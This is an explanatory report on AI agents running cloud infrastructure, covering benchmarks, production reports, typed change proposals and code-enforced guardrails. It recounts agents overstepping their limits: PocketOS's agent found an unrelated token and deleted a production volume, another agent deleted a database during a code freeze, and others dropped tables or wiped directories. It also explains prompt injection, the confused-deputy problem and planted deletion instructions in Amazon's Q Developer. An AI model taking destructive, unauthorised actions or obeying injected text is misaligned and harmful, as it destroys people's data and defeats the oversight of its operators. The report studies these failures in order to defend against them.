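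Time and load probably explain much of the poor repair rate. One simple agent repaired half the faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in the full runs. But in the shorter runs each fault stayed in place until the end, and several other conditions differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of load.

The results are also weak evidence of how well the strongest agents perform. Tian and colleagues chose two mid-priced models and kept each run under $8. They required an exact match for the location of a fault, so a correct answer worded differently scored nothing. Scores also varied by chance, with the simple agent's score on one application ranging from 7.3 to 20.1 across three random schedules. A better model with more time might score much higher, though the results don't show how much.

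### Reports from production

Operators of large systems report higher figures, mostly for diagnosis. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 internal services. When an alert fires, ordinary code first follows the chain of calls from the affected service and discards branches whose errors and delays don't fit the failure. It then places the unusual measurements on a fixed map of which kinds of problem can cause which others. Language models test the remaining explanations and write the report.

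The fixed map measurably improves accuracy. A language model working out causes from a few measurements reached 100% accuracy, but with many measurements its accuracy fell to about 30%. With constraints on which causes it could consider, accuracy stayed above 60%. KRCA diagnoses failures but does not carry out repairs. In an offline test on 300 real failures, its first answer named the right service 88% of the time and the right type of failure 79% of the time. In live use, it was correct on 82% of 483 incidents, and the average time to locate a cause fell from 52 minutes to 11.8.

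Balasubramanian summarises two other deployments from the abstracts of their papers. XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, with 94.6% accuracy, and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. DualLane reached 96.5% accuracy in offline tests and had 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. Production figures for agents' own mistakes are rare and valuable, but it is unclear from the summary what the 7.1% is a percentage of or how serious the errors were.

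Alibaba Cloud used agents to check its written instructions for mistakes by following them in its web console. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) reports that the agents audited more than 54,000 procedures and found 4,399 defects that the company confirmed. They completed only 76% of the procedures from start to finish, even though the work was routine and the steps were already written down.

The operators that built these agents also wrote the reports. They had real incidents and years of internal records, which no outside researcher can match. But they also chose which incidents to count and what made an answer correct, and they had a reason to make their systems look good.

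### Why the figures differ

The table gives the best result for the strictest measure of success in each benchmark, with two production reports for comparison.

| Source | Conditions | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraBench | One task, usually 30 minutes | Every check passes | 77.8% of attempts |
| SREGym | One failure scenario, 30 minutes | Correct diagnosis and working repair | 60.7% of runs |
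| Incident-Arena | One incident, one hour | Lasting repair within the permitted scope | 64.3% of trials |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults, 110 seconds per turn | All three stages, before the fault's removal | 3.4% of faults, in one application |
| KRCA | Production incidents | Correct diagnosis | 82% of incidents |
| XiHe | Production incidents | Correct diagnosis | 94.6% accuracy |

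In SREGym, agents that diagnosed a failure correctly went on to repair it 68% to 89% of the time. If KRCA's correct diagnoses led to repairs at the same rates, it would diagnose and repair 56% to 73% of incidents, close to the best benchmark results for single incidents. This calculation is rough because the systems and failures differ, but it suggests that the gap between production reports and benchmarks is smaller than it looks.

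Benchmark designers also look for hard problems. Fu and colleagues aimed their tasks at known weaknesses of leading models, and Gao and colleagues want strong agents to complete only about half of their next set of tasks. Many of the incidents at a company resemble earlier ones, and its agent can use records of how engineers resolved those. A benchmark score therefore probably understates how often an agent would succeed in routine work. A company's figure for its own agent may not hold at other companies or for unfamiliar failures.

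No two benchmarks used the same set of models, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models or judge how fast they are improving. The tests are also much too small to measure how often rare disasters happen. Even the 3,000 trials in Incident-Arena cover only 20 incidents.

### Infrastructure code in pull requests

Agents also change infrastructure by editing the files that declare it, usually through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can review before merging it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 such requests on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2025 to May 2026. Agents' requests grew from under 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total.

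Most of these came from "silent" agents, whose work developers usually submit under their own names, so the only signs of the agent are traces in the records of the change. Maintainers merged 87.4% of silent agents' requests and 78.9% of those in which the researchers found no sign of an agent. However, developers tend to use silent agents in projects that accept most requests anyway. Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' requests 4 percentage points less often than people's, and requests from openly identified agents 10.4 points less often.

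The agents' changes were about four times as large, with a median of 302 lines for silent agents and 71 for people, which gives reviewers more to check. Barrak and colleagues compared only one measure of quality closely. They examined 2,645 matched pairs of agent and human changes to AWS resources in the same projects, looking for six signs of waste or poor maintainability, such as oversized machines. Agents and people introduced at least one of these signs at similar rates, in 10.4% and 10.3% of changes respectively.

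The evidence on security and data loss, which these signs do not cover, is weaker. An estimated 14.2% of silent agents' requests broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's, but the difference could be due to chance. The risk depends on the type of work. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their requests broadened permissions. About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, but the researchers call this estimate tentative because their validation sample contained only three destructive changes. The researchers also did not track what happened after a merge, when a tool such as Terraform applies the change to the live system.

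## Why rules written in a prompt do not hold

Telling the shop's agent not to delete an archive is the simplest safeguard, but it only makes a deletion less likely. Most agents work from a system prompt, a block of text that the operator writes and the surrounding program places before everything else the model reads. An operator can add "Never delete a volume without asking" in a minute, without changing permissions or writing code. But this rule does not block the request that deletes the volume, and agents have broken such rules in tests and in live systems.

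### How a rule affects the model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible token given the text so far, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A rule in the prompt changes the probabilities. It may make a deletion a thousand times less likely, but not impossible, and the operator can't reliably determine the remaining probability. Removing the random choice makes the agent more consistent, but it will still delete a storage volume whenever the rest of the text makes deletion the most probable next step.

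The rest of the text is mostly about the task. The shop's agent has read an alarm, a report of a full disk and an error about the storage limit, all of which point towards freeing space. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that agents often bypass a warning when that looks like the way to reach their goal. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, and admits that such tools have made this easy. When one of them refuses a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed at the production database.

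Agents have also violated direct orders. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Nolan (2025) reported that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

Rules can also be lost during long jobs, because the agent's input grows with every tool result. When the input exceeds what the model can read at once, many agent programs replace the older part with a summary. They normally keep the system prompt, but a restriction that an engineer typed an hour earlier can disappear. Engineers could repeat every restriction in the system prompt, but models struggle to follow instructions when a prompt contains too many, according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Hong, She and colleagues (2026).

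Even a model that gives a rule full weight has to recognise when the rule applies. "Never delete production data" does not protect a production database that an agent mistakes for a test copy. Agents learn about a system from names, documents and command output, any of which may be out of date. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that, in one incident on its retail site, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Similarly, an agent could obey "never delete a backup" as it understands the word "backup" and still delete the old orders in the shop's archive.

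Code that relied on the same wrong label would make the same mistake. But a programmer can write code that blocks an action every time a required fact is missing. An instruction to "ask if unsure" depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which it is unlikely to do when its picture of the system is wrong but coherent.

### Instructions from outsiders

Some of the text an agent reads comes from people who have no authority over it. A support ticket contains whatever a customer typed. Web server logs record parts of each visitor's request, so anyone who can load the shop's home page can choose some of the words its agent reads during an incident. Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in such text.

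Older software had a similar weakness. Programs used to paste a visitor's input straight into a database query, which let visitors add their own commands. Engineers largely solved this by sending the query and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, and it receives the rule "ignore instructions in logs" through the same channel as the logs. Agent programs mark which text came from the operator and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are part of the input too, and the training only makes the model more likely to follow the operator.

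The attacker gains the use of the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. An access role does not prevent this, because the request comes from a program that is allowed to make it.

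Injected text can cause harm without looking like an order. If a false note said that a volume was a leftover approved for deletion, the shop's agent might delete the archive while following all its rules. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a low average failure rate gives little protection.

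Planted instructions have already reached a widely distributed product. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* describes a hacker who uploaded malicious code to Amazon's Q Developer assistant. The code contained instructions for the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. Because the instructions arrived inside the product itself, a company that carefully screened its own logs and tickets would not have caught them.

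### How often agents break written rules

Hong and colleagues measured how often agents break rules in their prompts, and whether ordinary code could enforce those rules. They first asked whether tests of agent safety state any rules. They found 553 papers by keyword search and narrowed them to 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety.

Of these 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety instructions and relied on its common sense. Another 19 (24%) set only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what was unsafe. Seven (9%) contained rules precise enough to check, and the researchers could not classify the other five. Unstated rules can also be inconsistent. One benchmark for sales software requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, a question about whether a potential customer is "qualified", but to answer a nearly identical question in another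 task. A good score on most of these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that an agent will follow a company's own rules.

The researchers then examined the rules for three kinds of agent: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. After they removed sentences that weren't requirements on the agents' behaviour, 126 requirements remained. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Five needed more demanding methods that track the order of the agent's actions or how information moves.

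The share was 17 of 18 requirements for the car, 42 of 51 for the airline, and 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical figure is the least reliable, because that benchmark had no safety rules and the researchers used language models to write some. Without the medical requirements, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%.

The remaining requirements concern tone, invented facts, the order of topics in a conversation and matters of judgement. Under one airline rule, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably tell what counts as asking. The airline could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code could enforce this, but it would annoy customers. Cloud rules probably also divide into those that code can enforce and those that need judgement. "Never open the database port to all addresses" concerns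 one field of one request, whereas "never delete data that somebody still needs" requires judgement unless the company keeps a list of the data it needs.

In the main experiment, the researchers put all the rules in the system prompt and ran the agents with and without code checks. The table shows the results for agents that had a specific tool for each kind of operation.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
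|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20%, with another 10% unclear | 68% | 70% |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

When the medical agent had only two general tools for sending web requests, it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with a manipulative user. Replacing them with eight specific tools reduced these rates to the 23% and 62% in the table, but task success also fell, from 64% to 59%.

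With code checks, violations fell to zero in every test. This was guaranteed, because the checks reject any call that breaks a rule they cover. The more informative result is that the checks did not reduce task success. Success rose in every comparison, though in the airline tests the rise could easily be due to chance, and for GPT-5 it was one extra task. In the medical tests, the gain was clear against the eight unchecked tools but not against the two general ones.

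Based on transcripts of the runs, the reason success did not fall seems to be that a rejected call returns an error explaining which rule the agent broke. The agent can then look for a permitted way to do the job. Without the check, it would have finished with the wrong result.

The violation rates are somewhat uncertain. Some checks needed information that the original tools didn't request, such as the identity of the customer who wanted to cancel. To count violations without influencing the agent, the researchers paused the run, went back a step and asked the model to repeat its call with the extra field. If the model couldn't fill in the field, they counted the run as unsafe. Some runs may therefore count as violations even though the action was allowed, because the agent didn't know whether it was. The samples were also small. GPT-5's 20% is ten runs out of 50, which is compatible with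 a true rate from about 10% to 34%.

The extra fields also limit what "zero" means. In the airline test, the check compares the ticket owner's identity with one the model supplies, so it passes if an impostor persuades the model to enter the owner's identity. A cloud guardrail would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent to report whether a database was in production. It would be better to check the company's own records.

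The results are less certain to carry over to cloud infrastructure. The agents in the study had a short, fixed list of tools, so code in front of those tools could check everything they did. An infrastructure agent often has a command line, which offers many ways to carry out the same deletion. Hong and colleagues class command-line agents as general-purpose and consider it far harder to write a complete set of rules for them. The 74% is therefore not an estimate for cloud operations, where a company would first have to restrict the agent to routes that its checks cover. In each of the three incidents below, an agent could reach production by a route that had no checks.

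### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. It had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

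The incident affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. There are no reports of lost data. The public accounts do not specify what changes the engineers had asked for, or whether Kiro had a written rule against deleting environments. The incident is therefore evidence that barriers were missing, but it may not have involved a broken prompt rule.

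Amazon rejects the newspaper's interpretation. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

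The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times about an outage involving Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon's explanation of the December incident is compatible with the employees' account, because a misconfigured role can make a deletion possible and an agent can then choose it. Amazon did not deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts without endorsing either. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped a person as well as an agent, but that does not mean a person would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon also says it has seen no sign that mistakes are more frequent with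 AI tools, but it has published no figures to support this.

After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, a safeguard that works whatever the agent decides. Conventional automation needs safeguards too. Engadget notes that Amazon attributed a more serious 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier, which disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, to a bug in its automation software.

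### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent the company's cloud provider, Railway, a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

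On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, but it later did. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer.

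Accounts disagree about which credential the agent used. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says it was an AWS key. Both first-hand accounts say it was a Railway token and reproduce the same command, which sends the token to Railway's interface.

The two companies disagree about how limited that token could have been. Crane created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab says Railway does offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS had a token for the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. By Railway's description, a token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from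 production. But apart from a separate sign-in system for third-party apps, none of the options Abdelwahab lists would have limited the token to changing domains, which was all Crane wanted.

Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and his own project's instructions contained safety rules. When he later asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. As quoted, that rule covers commands in git, a version control tool, so a deletion through Railway's interface arguably did not violate its wording, even though it defeated the rule's purpose. A longer list of forbidden commands might have covered this deletion but still missed other destructive actions.

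The agent's "confession" is also weaker evidence than Crane suggests. The model generated it after the deletion, in answer to his question, and it may be a plausible story rather than a record of what led to the deletion. The command is stronger evidence because neither company disputes that the agent sent it or that Railway carried it out at once.

Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface, which would have made this incident minor. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that with it "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong because a permitted tool can still act on the wrong database, and an agent that finds a powerful token on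 disk, as this one did, doesn't have to use the recommended connection.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model, and writes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many readers blamed Crane himself. Crane did leave a powerful token where an agent could find it, but a safeguard that depends on customers understanding the provider's permissions will fail for some of them.

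### A live database used as scratch space

In late July 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to help rebuild the comparison pages of a personal website. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer connected the agent directly to the site's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

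The loss came from "migrate diff", a harmless-sounding Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To work out one of those versions, the Prisma release in use empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays the project's past structural changes in it. The agent gave the production database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database and rebuilt its structure from an outdated set of changes.

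All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables vanished entirely because the outdated set did not include them. The agent noticed within minutes and told the developer it was to blame. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The reports rely largely on the developer's posts, so the details are less certain than in the PocketOS case, where two companies gave matching accounts of the command.

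No report mentions a prompt rule against destructive commands, and such a rule might not have helped. The command's name does not suggest that it deletes anything, so the model would have had to remember how Prisma treats shadow databases and notice that it had entered the wrong address. A filter that searched for words like "delete" would also have missed the command. A few lines of code comparing the shadow address with the production address would have caught the mistake, but Prisma's documentation only warned users not to use the same address for both databases. The developer could also have prevented the loss by giving the agent a separate test database or read-only access.

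Madden blames such losses on tools rather than agents. Prisma has an interest in that view, since he is promoting its new version, which has no shadow database. His diagnosis still fits the facts, because a tool that empties a database without requiring confirmation is dangerous whoever runs it. He also concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from connecting directly and doing anything those credentials allow.

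### Whether better models will be enough

One could object that these mistakes come from immature models. In the airline test, with the same rules and no code checks, GPT-4o broke an enforceable rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. If each new generation improves as much, better models might eventually fix the problem on their own.

The violation rate fell from 52% to 20%, a factor of 2.6, but a much larger improvement is still needed. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 10,000 changes a year, only about one change in a million could be harmful. Reaching that rate from 20% would take 13 more improvements of the same size. If the 10% of runs that were unclear were also violations, the improvement was only a factor of 1.7, and 23 more would be needed. This is a rough illustration, since many violations in the airline test were far less serious than a lost database, and two models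 are too few to establish a trend. Future models may improve faster. Still, a model can improve this much and remain unfit to guard a company's only backup.

Companies also tend to give better models more work. If GPT-5 handled three times as many airline tasks as GPT-4o, it would break more rules in total despite its lower violation rate. It might also get broader permissions, because people trust it more. A more capable agent is also better at working around faults, and the same skill helps it get around safeguards. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a token that nobody had given it.

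Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, but he was already using what he considered the best one on sale, with explicit safety rules. Claude Opus 5 came later. Besides the July database incident, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how it mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. The problem also affects other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool says that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset a password.

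These cases prove that newer models can still make such mistakes, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because the news does not report successful sessions. Rabanser and colleagues found fewer violations among the most recent models, but their sample was too small to detect rare disasters.

Even a model as reliable as a good engineer would need the controls that well-run companies apply to their engineers. Companies let engineers work in production even though they sometimes misread systems and delete databases, but well-run companies don't rely on good intentions alone. They limit permissions, require a colleague's approval for risky changes and keep backups where the same mistake can't reach them. The AWS engineers in the Kiro case would normally have needed such an approval. A model would perhaps need stricter controls, because it works faster and many copies of it can make the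 same mistake.

Better models will matter most for the rules that code cannot enforce, which made up 33 of the 126 requirements in the Carnegie Mellon study. In the online shop example, code cannot determine whether anyone still needs a volume that looks abandoned. A better model might check with the finance department before proposing to delete it.

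## Turning the model's plan into a proposal that can be checked

Code can enforce a rule such as "never open the database port to all addresses" only if it can read which port the agent plans to open and to which addresses. The agent must therefore state each change in a structured form, called a proposal, before it gets permission to carry out the change.

### Why shell commands are hard to check

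Many agents act by writing shell commands, the text that engineers type into a terminal. A program could inspect each command before it runs, but the text alone does not determine what the command will do, because the shell first replaces variables with their values, wildcards with lists of matching files, and nested commands with their output. This process, called expansion, can easily give a command too many or too few arguments, according to *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which cites a Steam script that wiped hard drives.

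Suppose the shop's agent writes a command that deletes every volume listed in a file called "unused.txt". The command looks the same whether the file lists an empty test volume or the volume that holds the old orders. A checker could open the file, but the contents may change before the command runs. To predict what a whole script will do, a checker also needs a complete description of every command in it, as *Caruca* (2025) explains for one analysis tool. But an agent can write and run a new program that has no description.

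With a structured tool, the agent fills in named fields and the tool sends a known type of request to the control plane. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, works this way. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an MCP connection exposes only declared operations, while a command line exposes everything it can do by default.

Structured tools don't necessarily make an agent better at its job. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with the command line on one software task and found that the same number of runs failed with each, though the MCP failures cost more. Agents had MCP tools available, but only six of 21 runs used them exclusively. Supplying better tools is therefore not enough if agents can still reach production through the command line.

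### Four interfaces compared

Yang and colleagues built a prototype agent for each of the four interfaces that engineers commonly use, and gave the agents tasks on Azure virtual machines. The table shows the success rates and average numbers of steps they reported for the agents. The last column lists what a checker could examine before anything changes.

| Interface | Creating machines | Changing machines | Monitoring | Available to a checker beforehand |
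|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming library | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps | A program, which may do anything its language allows |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step | A line of text before expansion |
| Infrastructure as code | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps | A list of planned differences |
| Web console | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps | The next click |

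The command line was quickest for creating machines, and the web console, which already displays much of what the agent needs, was best for monitoring. Infrastructure as code did poorly on changes overall, partly because the record of existing resources did not fit in the model's input. But it did best at turning a standard machine into a spot machine, because Terraform handles the steps itself. The other three agents failed when they tried to save the old machine's disk image.

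These success rates are too rough to rank the interfaces. The tests covered three creation tasks, three changes and five monitoring tasks. Every rate matches a whole number of tasks, so one task moves a score by 20 or 33 percentage points. The web agent also used a different model from the others, and all the models are now old. The differences in feedback probably matter more. Libraries, command lines and Terraform return error codes and logs that a model can use to correct itself, whereas a web page often shows only a vague message.

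Terraform can list the changes it would make before making them, an advantage of infrastructure as code that the success rates do not measure. An agent could use infrastructure as code for changes and still read the system through the command line. Yang and colleagues recommend combining interfaces in this way, with locks to stop two of them changing the same resource at once. *GUIOpsBench* (2026) notes that new features often appear in the web console before the programmable interfaces support them, so some work will remain there.

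### The firewall change as a typed proposal

In a typed proposal, a schema defines the fields and the values each one may hold. The agent's first repair for the shop's broken checkout might look like this.

| Field | What the schema accepts | The agent's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One resource in the shop's inventory | Firewall of the production orders database |
| Operation | One item from a fixed list | Add an inbound rule |
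| Port | A whole number from 1 to 65535 | 5432 |
| Source | A valid address range or a named group of servers | All addresses |
| Reason | Free text, with references to logs | Application connections time out because a rule is missing |
| Expected effect | A measurement and a time limit | Checkout errors fall below 1% within two minutes |
| Undo step | An operation from the same list | Remove the new rule |
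| State version | The version of the inventory and settings that the agent read | 214 |

A type check would reject a misspelled port or a nonexistent database, but it would accept this draft because "all addresses" is a valid range. Policy rules can catch the mistake later. The shop could also narrow the schema so that a database's source field accepts only named groups of servers. The agent could not then express the dangerous rule. It would have to name the group of application servers, which also solves the problem of their changing addresses. However, the agent could no longer give access to an outside accountant's computer, for example.

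The undo field helps with the proposal to delete the old orders. If the schema requires the identifier of a backup from which the shop could restore the volume, the agent cannot fill in the field truthfully. It might invent an identifier, so code has to look it up and confirm that the backup holds the same data.

The reason is for human reviewers and the records, and the checks ignore it. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) similarly proposes keeping the type of action, its arguments and its evidence separate from the model's prose. Its system also repeats the checks if the state has changed since the first check. In the earlier example, where two agents each delete a different copy of the old orders, this would stop the second deletion. The first deletion changes the inventory's version, so the system would check the second agent's proposal again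 and reject it because no other copy exists.

### The generate-check-repair loop

Models often get a proposal wrong on the first attempt, so many systems let them revise it. The model drafts the change, here as Terraform code, and a schema check finds missing fields and wrong types. Terraform then computes a plan, which lists everything it would create, change or destroy, and validators test the plan against further rules. If a check fails, the surrounding program adds the error to the model's input and asks for a revision. After a fixed number of attempts, the program stops and hands the task and the rejected drafts to a person.

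The plan is the most useful thing to check because it shows consequences that the code does not. In the spot machine example, it shows that Terraform would destroy the old machine. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that engineers can save a plan, convert it to a format that other programs can read, and later apply the saved plan. The validators can therefore check the same plan that is applied to the live system. The plan may include a code for why Terraform would replace a resource, but HashiCorp warns that these codes are only display hints and may change, so a validator should look for the deletion itself. Some values, such as an address that the provider has not yet assigned, remain unknown until Terraform applies the plan.

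*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) measured how much revision helps. With access to documentation, GPT-4o passed the schema check, the planning step and a policy check on 70.4% of 186 tasks at the first attempt. Up to three retries raised this to 84.4%. Schema failures fell from 27 to eight, but policy failures rose from nine to 14 because more drafts reached that check.

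Of those 14 policy failures, 11 disappeared when Jouini showed the model the text of the policies. Many of the policies required specific resource names that the task descriptions didn't include. The other three failures came from faults in the benchmark's rules. More attempts would not have solved either problem. An error message should therefore identify the rule the proposal broke, and a person needs to review cases where the rule itself may be wrong.

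A revision can also break something that worked. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed 5,968 series of Terraform drafts through up to five revisions by two older models. In 3.3% of the series, a security check that had passed for every resource it covered later failed for all of them. A looser count gave 13.8%. Agyekum and Santos regard most of the difference as an artefact of measurement, but the strict count misses some real failures, such as when one of two storage buckets loses its encryption. The true rate probably lies between the two. Checks usually failed because the model added, removed or renamed whole resources while fixing something else, so the loop should repeat every check after each revision and favour small edits. Agyekum and Santos suggest stopping after the third revision, when the average pass rate had nearly levelled off.

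### A multi-agent generator with checks at every stage

*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, October 2025) describes MACOG, a more elaborate version of this loop. It divides the work among eight agents, several of which mainly run ordinary tools. An "architect" turns a written request into a typed graph of resources and their connections, with requirements such as encryption or a maximum budget attached. A compiler turns the graph into a Terraform skeleton, and a model fills in the remaining fields. As the model writes, MACOG uses constrained decoding to block any token that would break Terraform's grammar or name a field the cloud provider does not have.

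MACOG then converts the finished code back into a graph and compares it with the original to catch lost requirements. It also runs schema, policy and cost checks and a trial deployment in a sandbox. It uses fixed rules to turn each error into a small edit, and repeats the process until every check passes or the attempts run out.

The researchers used IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 infrastructure requests. GPT-5 scored 12.5% with a few examples in its prompt, 35.8% when it could revise after reading error messages, and 54.9% with similar solved tasks to consult. With MACOG it scored 74.0%. Khan and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

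| Component removed | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Trial deployment | 56.9% |
| Policy checks | 61.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 64.9% |
| Static review of the code | 66.7% |
| Matching to the provider's current schema | 70.4% |
| Cost and capacity checks | 71.1% |
| Memory of earlier solutions | 72.2% |

The trial deployment and the policy checks mattered most, which suggests the gain came from testing drafts against something outside the model. The experiment does not show that eight agents are better than one, because Khan and colleagues did not give a single agent the same checks.

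The numbers may also be unreliable, because the caption of the main results table describes the MACOG column as "placeholder values", although the paper presents the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro figures as results elsewhere. The figures need replication before anyone relies on their size. Jouini's smaller experiment is better evidence that checks and revisions help.

### Salesforce's CPU settings

Salesforce, a business-software company, wanted an agent to reduce the processor capacity its services reserved. Sharma and Hegde report in *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* that 86% of containers were using less than 20% of the capacity they had requested. The obvious fix was to lower the requests, but several files could set the value for one service, with overrides for particular regions and environments. Experienced engineers often had to investigate to find which value was in force.

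The team began with a prompt that explained how to find and change the settings. Each unfamiliar arrangement of files needed another instruction or exception, until the prompt resembled "software written in English". Reliability did not improve meaningfully. The engineers then divided the work among several agents, upgraded the models and added reviewer agents. Even so, the same files and usage data could lead to different plans and code changes.

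They eventually stopped using the model for the calculation. An agent still reads the files, works out which setting takes precedence, and returns the result as structured data. A solver then calculates the new values using integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices under constraints. The calculation balances the saving against the complexity of the resulting configuration, and the same input always gives the same answer. Another agent edits the files and opens a pull request. Builds, code checkers and automated tests, rather than reviewer agents, determine whether the result is acceptable.

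Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically, but they give no error rates from before or after the change. Their account is useful mainly for its list of things that did not work, which engineers seldom publish. The new design still depends on the first agent. If that agent picks a setting that another file overrides, the solver will consistently calculate a value for the wrong place.

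### A reliability bound and its assumption

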